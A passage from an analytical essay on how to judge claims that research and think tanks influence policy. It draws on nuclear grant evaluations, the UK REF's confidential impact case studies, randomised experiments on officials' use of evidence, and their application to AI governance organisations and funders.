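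That makes it likely that the evaluation influenced the decision, but the MacArthur Foundation describes it as only one of several inputs. ORS had suggested clearer goals, better coordination between grantees and perhaps some work with the public, but had not recommended closure. A foundation with the same findings could have kept the programme with more modest aims or a later deadline. The programme's failure to reach its goals also does not show that the research was useless, because much of the decline in the treaty system came from Trump administration decisions that no think tank could have been expected to prevent.

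The MacArthur Foundation spent another $30 million on a closing phase. An evaluation of that phase, published by the foundation, found that MacArthur had left "at a sensitive moment", when global risks were heightened.

MacArthur later described the 2020 findings more favourably than ORS had. *Nuclear Challenges*, its web page about the programme, says that ORS found "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons". Gienapp and colleagues had called much of the progress "palliative", meaning that it slowed a decline, and found no evidence linking the grants to changes in the world's stockpiles of weapons-usable material. The web page also reports the missed goals, but anyone who read only its first sentence on the evaluation would think ORS had been much more positive.

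### When only the field is asked

ORS Impact had already evaluated a smaller nuclear programme, of 128 grants worth $24.7 million, for the Hewlett Foundation. The evaluation, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), credits the programme with building the campaign that helped secure the adoption of New START, a 2010 arms treaty between the United States and Russia. The 35 interviewees were 15 grantees, seven advisers and foundation staff, four funders, and nine experts and leaders in the field, with no separate group for serving officials.

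Grantees, funders and advisers could describe how the campaign worked, but senators and their staff would have known more about whether it changed any votes. ORS deliberately did not assess how far the programme had contributed to policy victories, because these depend so much on events outside grantees' control. That is a reasonable choice for an evaluation meant to improve grantmaking, but it makes the credit for New START less convincing.

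For *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, Onderco (2025) asked people who work on nuclear risk to define impact for themselves. Some counted being included in discussions or giving a conference talk as impact. Campaigners for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons were delighted with their success, although the treaty has not led to any disarmament. American experts, who cared more about arms control between the United States and Russia, were often gloomy. If an evaluator had asked both groups to rate their impact out of ten, the scores would have measured different things.

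Onderco concludes that civil society has "not really" reduced the risk of nuclear use directly, but has brought new people and ideas into the debate. Most of the interview transcripts are public, so readers can check his interpretation. Interviewees could review the transcripts before publication, and two withdrew their consent. People who know their names will appear are also likely to be more careful about what they reveal, so publishing transcripts would be hard to combine with asking about confidential advice.

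### Unofficial diplomacy

MacArthur also funded unofficial diplomacy. In Track 2 dialogues, experts and former officials from different countries meet without formally representing their governments. Track 1.5 dialogues also include serving officials. Gienapp and colleagues found that such meetings kept communication open between Americans and Russians, and that those on Iran and North Korea sometimes carried unofficial messages from the US government. But the meetings did not lead to more productive official talks with Russia or North Korea.

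That finding is hard to interpret. The dialogues may have kept relations from getting even worse, which nobody could observe, or they may have made little difference because governments that wanted to talk would have found another channel. An evaluator could ask officials whether they learned anything in a dialogue that they could not have learned elsewhere, though the most useful answers might be classified.

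For a larger study, independent evaluators examined more than 100 dialogue projects that the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) had funded over 25 years in countries such as Iraq, Libya and Nepal. They looked at "transfer", in which better understanding spreads from the few participants to the communities they represent. According to USIP, projects since about 2000 had been more successful than earlier ones. The trend may be real, but people also remember recent projects better and can find records of them more easily. USIP's *Report on Dialogue Projects and Transfer* thanks institute staff for their guidance, comments and participation, so the evaluators were not entirely independent of the institute.

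Other work on these dialogues is cautious. USIP's *Track 2 Dialogues*, a review of the evidence, calls some of that evidence "dubious". *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* points out that a standard test is difficult because each dialogue is different, and that some people want to measure value for money while others want to measure the effect on the conflict. Dialogues about AI between Chinese and American experts would pose the same difficulties.

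### Evaluations of AI governance work

A brief search found no independent evaluation of an AI governance organisation or grant programme. The European AI & Society Fund (2023) has published a summary of its grantees' reports on their own work. One of its key findings is that all of them significantly increased their capacity thanks to the funding. The grantees had the same reason as MacArthur's to please their funder.

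The grantees reported in April 2023, shortly before the European Parliament voted on its position on the EU AI Act. The Fund wrote its summary after the vote and took the result into account. The original reports could be useful to an evaluator because the grantees wrote them before they knew which of their efforts would seem successful.

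## Research impact case studies and confidential submissions

British universities must submit their claims of influence to assessors, who can read confidential evidence. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a national exercise that grades university research, and its results guide the distribution of about £2 billion of public money a year. It took place in 2014 and 2021, and submissions for the next round, REF 2029, are due by 24 November 2028. Impact outside academia makes up 25 per cent of the overall score, according to the REF 2029 overview (REF 2029, 2025; finalised November 2026).

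If the money followed that weighting exactly, impact would be worth about £500 million a year. Universities submitted 6,781 impact case studies in 2021, so the average one would bring in about £74,000 a year until the next round. Universities therefore have a strong reason to take these claims seriously and to make them sound as impressive as possible.

### What goes into a case study

An impact case study is a short structured account of how research led to an effect outside academia. Expert panels of academics and some research users grade the case studies in 34 subject areas, according to NCCPE's *Research Excellence Framework*. In AI policy, one of these users might be a civil servant who knows how ministries work in practice.

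In December 2025, REF 2029 (2025) published detailed rules for the next round. The main text of a case study can run to 2,200 words, of which the rules suggest 100 for a summary, 600 for the research and 1,500 for the impact. A university can also list up to six pieces of research and ten sources that corroborate its claims. The impact must have occurred between August 2020 and July 2028, but the research can date from as early as 2008.

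Panels grade each impact on its reach and significance. Imperial College London's *Engagement and impact* defines reach as the extent and diversity of the people who benefit, and significance as how much better off they are. A university that had written the memo on reporting thresholds might argue that the rule reached every developer of large AI systems in the country. The rule's significance would be harder to show, because the university would need evidence that somebody was better off once the ministry knew about large training runs.

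The definition of impact covers effects on awareness and understanding as well as on policy, so changing what officials believe can count even if no rule changes. Preventing harm also counts, but future effects do not. A researcher who hopes to prevent an AI catastrophe in the 2030s could claim credit for a safety rule adopted in 2027, but not for preventing the catastrophe.

Research can qualify without being public. A confidential report is eligible if, during the permitted period, the university lodged it with the organisation it was written for. An unpublished memo to a ministry could therefore support a case study, provided it contained research and not just advice.

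### A strict test and a short form

The research must have made a "distinct and material contribution" to the impact. Under REF 2029, this means that without the research, the impact "would not have occurred or would have been significantly reduced". If the panel decides the research did not contribute in this way, the case study gets the lowest grade, unclassified.

The REF's definition of impact is a counterfactual test, stricter than anything in contribution analysis. Mayne would accept that research contributed to a decision the government would have reached anyway, but that research would fail the REF's test. Two studies would also fail if either alone would have been enough to produce the decision.

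However, the size of the contribution matters much less once a case study has passed, because reach and significance describe the impact, not the university's share of it. Suppose one university supplied a single necessary definition in a national AI law, while another wrote a city's entire policy on buying AI systems. The first university would probably have the stronger case study, although it did far less of the work.

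The form does little to help panels apply the test. A university must explain how its research led to the impact and acknowledge other important research that contributed, but it does not have to discuss causes other than research, such as an election promise or a lobbying campaign. Each case study should also give the panel enough information to judge it without following up references or relying on what members already know.

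LawAI's part in the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws shows why this matters, although LawAI is not a British university. If an account of the episode mentioned the 17 Republican governors, it would be hard to show that the moratorium would have survived without LawAI. A panel that didn't follow American politics might well accept that claim if the account left the governors out and described only the flaw in the compromise, the coalition's letter and Senator Blackburn's withdrawal.

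The rules are stricter for advisory work. A university must show that the researcher's appointment or the specific advice was based at least partly on its research. GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair for the EU Code of Practice. To claim impact from that role under this rule, GovAI would have to connect a particular paper to his appointment or to something he proposed.

### Sources that panels rarely read

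Corroborating sources must come from outside the university, and each must support a specific claim. They can be public documents, confidential reports, written statements, or people who have agreed to answer questions. A university can name up to five people, whose names go into a separate part of the submission that the REF does not publish. An official could therefore confirm a claim without any public record of it.

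These sources are for audits, though, not for grading the case study. A panel can request an audit, and the REF team also audits a proportion of cases. If a case isn't audited, the official may never get a call.

A list of ten sources makes a claim look well supported even when nobody has read them. The chance of catching a false claim is the share of cases audited multiplied by the chance that an audit exposes it. For example, if the REF audited 10 per cent of cases at random and an audit exposed half of the exaggerations, 95 per cent of exaggerations would go undetected. A university that cared only about money would then gain from exaggerating unless the penalty was at least 19 times the benefit, though most researchers have better reasons to be honest than fear of a penalty.

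### How a panel gets to see confidential evidence

To submit confidential material that is not classified, a university needs permission from the organisation concerned, and it confirms that it has this permission when it submits the case. The organisation can give permission without agreeing with the claim. For example, a ministry might let a university describe a confidential memo without checking whether the memo made any difference.

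The permission rule also gives the ministry a veto. The ministry may approve a case study that makes it look open to good advice and refuse one about research that exposed a mistake. The confidential cases that panels see could therefore show more cooperation and less criticism than the research as a whole.

The university then names any panel members or assessors it believes have a conflict of interest, and the REF team withholds the case study from them. This stops a commercial rival from reading a company's secrets. But under the December 2025 rules, the university only has to believe that a conflict exists, and in a small field the excluded person may be the one who knows that another institute sent the ministry the same idea.

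Everyone else who handles the case study, including observers and administrators, is bound by a confidentiality agreement. A panel's chair can also restrict access to commercially sensitive material, or show some members only a redacted version. These limits partly protect the members, since a researcher who reads about a company's unpatented invention may later have trouble proving that a similar idea was their own.

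Universities also have to control who sees the evidence before they submit it. King's College London's *REF 2021 Impact Case Study Guidance* sorted case studies into six levels, from those anyone could read to those that only people with a security clearance could review, even within the university. The University of Sussex (2024) uses similar levels in a consent form for future assessments. This makes it easier to ask an official for evidence, because the official can choose how widely it is shared.

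### Cleared reviewers for classified cases

If only people with national security clearance may read the evidence, a confidentiality agreement is not enough, and the university has to ask the REF for permission well before the main deadline. The request describes the broad nature of the research or impact, how sensitive the material is and what clearance a reviewer would need, without including the material itself.

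The REF grants permission if its ordinary confidentiality arrangements are inadequate and it is practicable to find assessors with the right clearance and expertise and no direct conflict of interest. These assessors then read the full case study, while the rest of the panel sees only the outline. The REF publishes no details.

REF 2014's *Impact case studies that include confidential information* already contained this route, and the later rounds have kept most of it:

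| | 2014 | 2021 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requests | December 2012 | May, September and December 2019 | First deadline in spring 2027 |
| What could be too sensitive for an ordinary panel | The impact | The research, the impact or both | The research, the impact or both |
| Who could assess it | Cleared panel members, or extra assessors who also graded ordinary cases | Cleared panel members or extra assessors | Cleared panel members or extra assessors, with enough cleared people in the wider pool to keep grading consistent |

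The 2014 condition that extra assessors also grade ordinary cases was sensible. Before grading begins, assessors practise on the same examples so that they apply the same standard, which the REF calls calibration. An assessor who had read only one classified case would not know whether it was better than the average public one. Secrecy can also make ordinary advice seem more important than it was.

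According to the December 2025 rules, the REF team was still working with the government on a secure route for 2029. In slides presented in February 2026, REF 2029 (2026) still said that full guidance would come later. On 11 November 2026, REF 2029 (2026) published the final guidance and panel criteria and confirmed its approach to security-classified research. The guidance includes a procedure for requesting the assessment of classified case studies, and *Panel criteria and working methods* has annexes on conflicts of interest and on confidentiality and information security. Guidance on audits is due in spring 2027.

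Finding suitable assessors could still be difficult in a field as small as AI governance. Suppose 40 people in Britain know enough to judge a classified case on AI security, and ten of them have the necessary clearance. People usually get clearance because they work with the government, so perhaps seven of the ten have worked with the authors or on the decision. That leaves three possible assessors, and the REF would have to turn the case away if none of them was available.

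### What the public sees afterwards

Universities decide what to remove from a case study before publication. REF 2021 listed acceptable reasons for doing so, including national security, breach of confidence and the premature release of information about policy. Even when one of these reasons applied, a university was supposed to withhold information only if publishing it was likely to harm a person or organisation. If the case study no longer made sense after redaction, the university could keep all of it private.

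REF 2021's *Guidance on redacting impact case studies for publication* states that a name, or even an organisation's involvement, may need protection. It gives universities principles for redaction but leaves the decisions to them. The public, much like a donor reading an annual report, therefore sees only what the institution chose to disclose, whereas the panel has normally read the full text.

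The public database for 2021 contains 6,361 case studies, 420 (about 6 per cent) fewer than universities submitted. Universities presumably withheld most of these. The database includes redacted case studies, which would add to the number with some private content. The gap doesn't show how many cases were classified or how many of the withheld ones concerned government policy.

After the 2021 assessment, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that held the files, was to destroy the full versions of redacted and withheld case studies and keep only what it had published. If someone asked for a destroyed file under the Freedom of Information Act, UKRI would refer them to the university. The 2014 and 2029 rules also provide for destruction.

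Destroying the REF's files makes it safer for a ministry to give permission, but it also means that nobody can use them later to check the panel's judgement. Historians can compare RAND's study of air bases with Air Force records from the 1950s, but they will be able to learn why a panel in 2029 believed a confidential claim about AI policy only if the university and the ministry have kept their own records.

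Even the grades are hard to interpret, because the REF publishes the share of a department's impact at each of four star levels, not a grade for each case study. If a department submitted one public case and one private case, and half of its impact got four stars and half got two, outsiders could not tell which case got which grade. Only the head of the university receives the panel's feedback, and there is no appeal.

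### How the system affects what universities write

In *Writing impact case studies* (2020), Bella Reichard, Mark Reed and colleagues compared high- and low-scoring case studies from 2014. The high-scoring ones were more specific about who had benefited and how much. They also linked the research to the impact more explicitly, and they expressed less uncertainty than academic writing usually does.

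This doesn't prove that confident writing raises grades, especially since the comparison on uncertainty is with academic writing in general, not with low-scoring case studies. A department whose research clearly changed a law has less to be uncertain about, so better evidence may explain both the grade and the style. But panels mostly judge the text alone, so style probably makes some difference. LawAI's most defensible claim is that its reading of the compromise "may have helped" advocates persuade Blackburn, but a university hoping for four stars would have an incentive to leave out the "may".

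Universities also try to learn from past case studies. Imperial's resources for its researchers include a directory of 2021 case studies with known scores. Researchers could learn from these how to collect better evidence, or only how to imitate the writing of those that scored well.

There is more direct evidence of exaggeration in grant applications. Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed academics in Britain and Australia for *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (2017), and some admitted embellishing the impact they expected their research to have. Nobody could check those predictions at the time. A REF case study leaves less room for invention because it describes something that has already happened and comes with sources. The pressure is similar, though, and an academic who has promised a funder a change in policy may later feel obliged to find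 one.

RAND Europe (2023) analysed more than 6,000 of the 2021 case studies for Research England and UKRI, aiming to build a structured dataset and examine the sector's impact "as represented by" the case studies. An analysis like this can show in which subjects claims of influence on government are most common, and could help an evaluator find similar cases to compare. It cannot show how many of the claims are true, because the dataset reproduces any mistakes in the case studies.

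### Choosing the strongest cases and sharing the credit

The REF tells universities to select their strongest case studies and does not expect them to be representative. Readers of REF case studies know this, but a donor may assume that the case studies in an annual report are typical.

The number of case studies depends on the size of the department. Departments with fewer than 10 full-time researchers may submit just one, those with 10 to 20 have to submit two, and those with 60 to 90 have to submit five. Larger departments cannot rely on their single best case study, because a missing one counts as unclassified.

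This quota limits how much luck can help. Suppose a department makes five policy proposals a year for eight years, and the government has a 10 per cent chance of adopting each of the 40 regardless of the department's work. The department has a 92 per cent chance of at least two apparent successes, but only a 37 per cent chance of at least five. If it has to submit five case studies rather than two, it is more likely to have to include one with little apparent impact.

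The number of case studies a department submits grows more slowly than its research staff. A department of ten submits one for every five researchers, while a department of 170 submits one for about every 21. The larger department has more work to choose from for each case study, so its case studies might be better on average even if its researchers were no more influential.

Several universities can also claim the same impact, even in the same words, if each made a distinct and material contribution. That can be fair, because a law may have needed research from all of them. But anyone who adds up successes in the database could count one AI law several times.

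REF 2029 also drops the 2021 requirement that the research behind a case study reach a two-star standard of quality. The REF's organisers considered this requirement burdensome and unfair to valuable local research. The work still has to meet the REF's definition of research, but a mediocre study that changed a national policy could now support a case study. Weiss worried about officials adopting wrong ideas, and panels no longer have to check a study's quality before they assess its effect.

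### Accountability, learning and the Australian alternative

The REF's managers defend assessing impact as a way of accounting for public money. The public pays for university research and is entitled to some evidence of what it gets in return. A selection of the best cases can provide that evidence by showing whether a department has produced anything of value outside academia. But a funder deciding whether to pay for the next memo needs to know how valuable the average one is, and the REF was not designed to measure that.

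Defenders can also argue that case studies help researchers learn from each other. The REF publishes them in a searchable database that anyone can reuse, so a researcher who has never briefed a minister can read how others did it. The 2029 rules encourage universities to describe how they worked with officials as well as what they achieved. But departments have no reason to submit briefings that failed, and the most sensitive cases are missing. Readers might learn that successful researchers met officials early, for example, but not how many unsuccessful ones did the same.

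The Australian Research Council tried a different approach in 2018. It rated each impact as high, medium or low, and separately rated what the university had done to bring it about. No funding depended on the results. The government abandoned the exercise after a review of the council.

The separate rating has an advantage when evidence is private, because a university can document its own briefings and its plan for reaching officials even if the ministry will not reveal what it did with them. The university can also get credit for a sensible effort that failed because the government changed. But the rating rewards activity, so an institute could do well on it for years without influencing anyone. Removing the money reduces the temptation to exaggerate, but it also gives universities less reason to track down an official who might confirm a claim.

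### What think tanks could borrow

Only universities and similar institutions can take part in the REF, so most AI governance organisations have no equivalent assessor. People who work in a university but are employed by a charity or other outside body are a partial exception. Their research can count if their job includes research and they clearly did it in the department that submits it. The university would make the claim, so the outside employer would still have no assessment of its own.

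Think tanks could use the case study format even without an assessor to review their claims. The simplest improvement would be to cite an outside source for every specific claim. Gradient Institute, for example, could support its 80 per cent figure by listing the guides, its role in each, and a government office that could confirm that role.

Think tanks could also use the REF's definition of a contribution. Each could write one sentence on how the decision would have differed without its research and, though the REF does not require this, another on causes unrelated to research. ControlAI, for example, would have to explain why the House of Lords would not have held its two debates on superintelligence without ControlAI's work. Think tanks could also adopt a quota of case studies based on staff numbers, so that an institute with 60 researchers could not base its reputation on one bill.

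Officials might agree to more than think tanks expect if asked early. Under the REF's rules, universities seek permission from the organisation concerned, and a think tank could do the same when it delivers a memo, rather than waiting until it needs evidence of its influence. A ministry that forbids publication may still be willing to confirm privately that it received the memo, or to let one trusted person read it.

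The hardest part of the REF's system to replace is the assessor who can read confidential evidence. A think tank can offer to show its evidence to anyone its ministry contacts approve, but a small donor has neither the clearance nor the time to read it. The REF can provide such assessors because it has public money to distribute, government cooperation and hundreds of academics who have agreed to follow its rules. An independent review scheme for think tanks would need substitutes for all three.

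## Experiments on whether research changes policy decisions

The REF requires universities to claim that an impact would not have happened without their research, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it in a single case. Experiments address this problem by comparing groups. If researchers randomly choose which officials hear about a study, the other officials' behaviour shows roughly what the chosen ones would have done without it. This is especially useful when evidence is private, because the researchers only need to know what each group did afterwards, not what anyone said in a meeting.

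### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

Brazil has more than 5,000 mayors, who have a lot of power over local policy. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the national confederation of municipalities, which holds a convention for newly elected mayors. In 2016 they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor presented the results of several randomised trials of such letters. The other 937 mayors got no invitation.

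About 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached someone in 81 per cent of them. In the uninvited group, 31.7 per cent of respondents said their municipality used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

Most invited mayors did not attend, so the invitation itself raised adoption by only about four percentage points. The estimated effect of attending is also imprecise. Even with 1,818 municipalities, it has a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

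Other results make the effect more believable. Tax officials gave much the same answers as mayors, and their beliefs about the letters also became more accurate. Attendance had no effect on the use of electronic procurement, which was unrelated to the session. But Hjort and colleagues cannot rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well. The ten points may therefore partly reflect the mayors' trust in the confederation rather than the influence of the research.

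### American cities that ran their own trials

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to government letters and emails. In one trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines got a simplified letter and others got the usual one. Two to six years later, the cities were using the changes tested in 27 per cent of the trials.

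The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. Cities adopted 30 per cent of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit, and 25 per cent of those whose measured effect was negative. They adopted 38 per cent of the changes in the top third by effect size and 17 per cent of those in the bottom third, but that difference could be due to chance.

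Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent a letter or email of that kind. When it did, the city kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases, compared with only 6 of 52 when the trial had introduced a new communication. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia, since staff can easily reword a letter they already send, while someone has to make room for a new one. In a follow-up survey, city employees thought that leaders making adoption a priority would help more than stronger evidence would.

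The 27 per cent adoption rate does not measure the effect of the trials, because there was no comparison group of cities without them. The cities had also volunteered and helped to design the changes. The gap between 25 and 30 per cent better indicates how much the findings themselves added, though it is small and uncertain. Working with the team may have influenced the cities more than the results did.

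### How far officials change their minds

Hjort and colleagues ran a separate experiment on beliefs with 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors. Each estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. They also had tickets for a lottery with a trip to the United States as the prize, and could then give some up to see the results of a real study. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36.

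In the first round, officials who saw a result moved their estimates about 37 per cent of the way towards it on average, but 28 per cent did not move at all and 15 per cent moved away from it. Rounding may explain some of this, because officials could answer only in fixed steps.

Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville did similar work with 400 participants at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants allocated outside money between programmes, which DellaVigna and colleagues class as a mostly hypothetical choice. According to Hjort and colleagues' summary, the median participant gave new evidence a weight of 0.5, meaning they moved halfway towards it. Participants responded more to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was.

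The Brazilian officials made a similar mistake about uncertainty, though they did not favour good news. One study had 10.9 times the sample of another, so its findings should have counted for about 10.9 times as much relative to the officials' earlier beliefs, but the officials gave them 1.8 times as much weight.

An official can also accept a finding and still choose the policy that did worse. Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa (2025), in *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, tested two ways of getting people in Japan to walk more. Paying them added about 1,000 steps a day, while incentives linked to charity added none. The 2,400 local officials and private-sector employees surveyed greatly overestimated the effect of the charity-linked incentives. A separate exercise showed that policymakers cared about other outcomes as well as steps, so better evidence about steps might not have changed their choice.

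Disappointing results can put officials off research too. Briscese and List showed policymakers that an incentive to open college savings accounts had no effect. They became less optimistic about the incentive and less keen on experiments.

### Legislators and AI

Laws on AI depend on legislators, who may respond differently from mayors. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, points out that theories of lobbying assume information affects which policies legislators support, though there is little direct evidence for this. To test it, Zelizer prepared 16 briefings on real bills for about 75 legislators in a southern US state and randomly assigned who was briefed on which bill. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, cite an experiment in which legislators who received a nonpartisan technical briefing on a bill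 were 60 per cent more likely to support it. However, one legislator's support rarely decides whether a bill passes.

The closest thing to a trial of AI governance research is an email experiment by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. In late 2021, with a nonpartisan AI think tank, they emailed all roughly 7,300 US state legislators, varying the message at random (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some legislators got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only some background about the think tank. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar.

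The Schiffs measured engagement by counting link clicks, registrations and attendance. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control email, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. The Schiffs treat the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics did as well as those about economic competition.

These are relative increases. If 3 per cent of the control group had responded, a 34 per cent increase would mean that about 4 per cent of those sent a story responded. A legislator may have clicked on the fact sheet without reading it, or an assistant may have clicked. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT was released. Legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to engage, so the effect may have shrunk as more states passed such laws.

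Nobody appears to have published a later randomised test of AI policy outreach to officials. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports an experiment on AI with members of the UK Parliament, but it concerned nuclear threats. The MPs read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia's warning to NATO varied. The results gave some evidence that a threat to use an automated launch system was more credible than one that left the decision to people. Automation made members of the public, but not MPs, more likely to expect an accidental launch, so experiments on the public are a poor substitute for experiments on officials.

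Two registered experiments may eventually help, but neither registration includes results. *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (2025) compares policymakers' preferences for evidence summaries by experts and by AI. *Do Policymakers Distinguish Correlation from Causation?* (2026) concerns a skill that readers of impact claims need.

### A starting estimate for evaluators

Experiments can supply an evaluator's prior, or starting belief. Let b be the chance that a government would adopt a policy without the research, and let e be the amount by which the research raises that chance. Once the government has adopted the policy, the probability that the research made the difference is:

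e / (b + e)

This assumes that the research never puts off a government that would otherwise have acted. If the mayors who attended the Brazilian session would otherwise have used reminders as often as the uninvited group, the results give these starting estimates:

| What the evaluator knows | Chance that the session made the difference |
|---|---|
| The mayor was invited | 4% |
| The mayor attended | 10% |
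| The mayor was invited, and the municipality uses reminders | 11% |
| The mayor attended, and the municipality uses reminders | 25% |

Evaluators usually arrive after a success, so the relevant rows are the last two, which are both well below 50 per cent. If an evaluator started at 25 per cent and found identical text, Befani's values would raise belief in the claim to 77 per cent, compared with 91 per cent from a start of 50 per cent. But the 25 per cent could be anything from zero to about 40 per cent across the confidence interval for the session's effect, so an evaluator should try several starting points and report how much the answer changes.

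The starting estimate also depends on what the institute claims. Suppose a ministry was 80 per cent likely to adopt a reporting threshold for AI training runs, and a memo added five percentage points. If the ministry then adopts one, the probability that the memo caused the decision is only 6 per cent. If the ministry had a 1 per cent chance of choosing one unusual number without the memo, and the memo again added five points, the probability is 83 per cent. An institute's claim to have supplied a distinctive detail is therefore more plausible than a claim to have caused the whole rule. DellaVigna and colleagues' results also suggest that changing something a government already does is easier than starting something new.

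### From tax letters to national AI rules

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. By contrast, a national AI rule may need the agreement of several people, and companies may lobby against it. Suppose three officials must all agree, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. If a briefing raises one official's chance by ten points, to 60 per cent, the chance that all three agree rises by only 2.5 points, from 12.5 to 15 per cent.

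The evidence also differs, because the mayors heard about trials that had measured how much more tax people paid. Nobody has randomly assigned a reporting threshold to some countries and counted the accidents, so a memo on reporting thresholds has to rely much more on argument. The source matters too, since state legislators trust university research more than research from think tanks and advocacy groups, according to Scott and colleagues' review of earlier work.

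Some evidence suggests the effect could be larger. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that local officials felt uncertain about AI and unprepared to make decisions about it. People with no firm view may be easier to persuade. National governments also sometimes act readily on trials. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study of 633 policies that China tried out in some regions. China later introduced 54 per cent of them nationally, although governments tend to try out policies they already like.

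Ten points is probably too high for a single memo proposing a new national AI rule. One to five points seems more reasonable, but that is a judgement, since no experiment has measured the effect. An average may also hide opposite reactions. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, found that the same material on child welfare and mental health affected Democratic and Republican legislators' engagement differently, and AI regulation also divides the parties.

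### Randomising outreach

AI governance groups could measure some of their own effects by briefing policymakers in random order. Suppose a group wants to brief 200 legislative offices but has time for only 20 a month. It could draw lots for the order and use the offices still waiting as a control group. It could then compare the public actions of briefed and waiting offices, such as sponsoring a bill, without asking anyone to reveal a private conversation.

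Without a control group, an organization that briefs officials could easily take credit for a general trend. In a survey of local US officials, support for AI regulation rose significantly between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Any organization that surveyed officials before and after its briefings in those years would probably have seen support rise, even if the briefings had no effect.

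Contamination of the control group is harder to avoid. Legislators follow better-informed colleagues, according to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. When a legislator joins a new committee mid-term, their usual co-sponsors start voting with them more often on the committee's subjects. If a briefing raised support by nine points and a third of that effect spread to the control group, the measured difference would be only six points. People are also more likely to pass on a briefing if it is more persuasive.

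A group could brief whole state legislatures instead of individual offices, so that colleagues would all be in the same arm of the experiment. This would make the results much less precise, because legislators in one state tend to resemble each other. With 7,300 legislators in 50 states and a fairly weak correlation of 0.05 within each state, the sample would give only about as much precision as 885 independent legislators. *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use*, a registered trial, accounts for this resemblance by grouping legislators by state legislature in its analysis.

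Samples are even smaller at the national level. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a trial with 96 congressional offices. The trial's organisers believe it was the first randomised trial in Congress aimed at improving the use of research. If 20 per cent of offices would take some action anyway, a trial with 48 offices in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the share rose to about 47 per cent. Detecting a rise to 30 per cent would take about 590 offices, but Congress has only 535 voting members.

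When only a few people make the decision, a group could randomise proposals rather than people. It might list 20 policies it supports, pick ten at random, and brief officials only on those. One group would learn very little from this, because even if briefings doubled the chance of adoption from 10 to 20 per cent, it would expect only two of the briefed policies to be adopted and one of the others. Detecting that effect reliably would take about 400 proposals, or 20 from each of 20 institutes, and the institutes would have to avoid briefing officials on each other's control proposals. Randomisation cannot show whether a single confidential memo to one ministry made a difference.

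Drawing lots to decide who receives research raises ethical questions, especially if a group believes its advice could prevent a disaster. In a trial during the COVID-19 pandemic, Scott and colleagues assigned 3,034 state legislators to receive research by email and only 1,016 to the control group, because they thought it would be unethical to withhold information from more people than the statistics required. A random order is easier to defend when a group cannot brief everyone at once, since some offices have to wait anyway. Urgent warnings should go to everyone. Officials may resent finding out later that they were part of an experiment, so a group that depends on their trust should consider telling them in advance.

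Finally, the group has to choose what to measure. Scott and colleagues sent legislators up to 75 emails over about a year and found that recipients wrote 24 per cent more social media posts about COVID-19 containing research language. The posts were public, so measuring them needed no interviews, but a legislator can quote a study online and still vote against its recommendation.

Counting AI bills would be closer to policy but still misleading. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, found that one in four state AI bills only set up task forces, studies or reports. Votes on a particular clause would be a better measure for a group that wants to change the law, though few clauses get a separate vote. Surveys could provide some of the missing evidence if enough legislators answered. Schiff, in *How new issues become polarized*, received answers from 129 state legislators,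 fewer than 2 per cent of the total.

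## How funders and researchers can guard against self-serving claims

An institute that claims influence usually needs another grant, and the programme officer who recommended its last grant needs that grant to have succeeded. Both benefit from the claim that the institute's work changed a law, so neither has much reason to look for other explanations. They may also know the same officials, who might confirm the claim to please either of them.

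Mark Schmitt, a political scientist who used to work at a foundation, complained in Firetail's *A shield not a sword* that "so much evaluation is just self-justification". In *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, Jack Lewars describes a grantee he encountered while advising large donors. It presented its 20 policy recommendations as a success but admitted, when pressed, that only 20 per cent of them had led to any action. A commenter on the article recalls a group that boasted of placing someone in government who wrote a memo on AI safety for the National Security Council. About a week before the group made this boast, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

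Funders of AI governance are close to the work they judge. Coefficient Giving is hiring grantmakers and "policy entrepreneurs" for one US AI policy team. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, points out that many organisations that test AI models share funders with the policy groups that want governments to rely on such tests. A funder of both has two reasons to welcome a claim that research persuaded a government to adopt testing.

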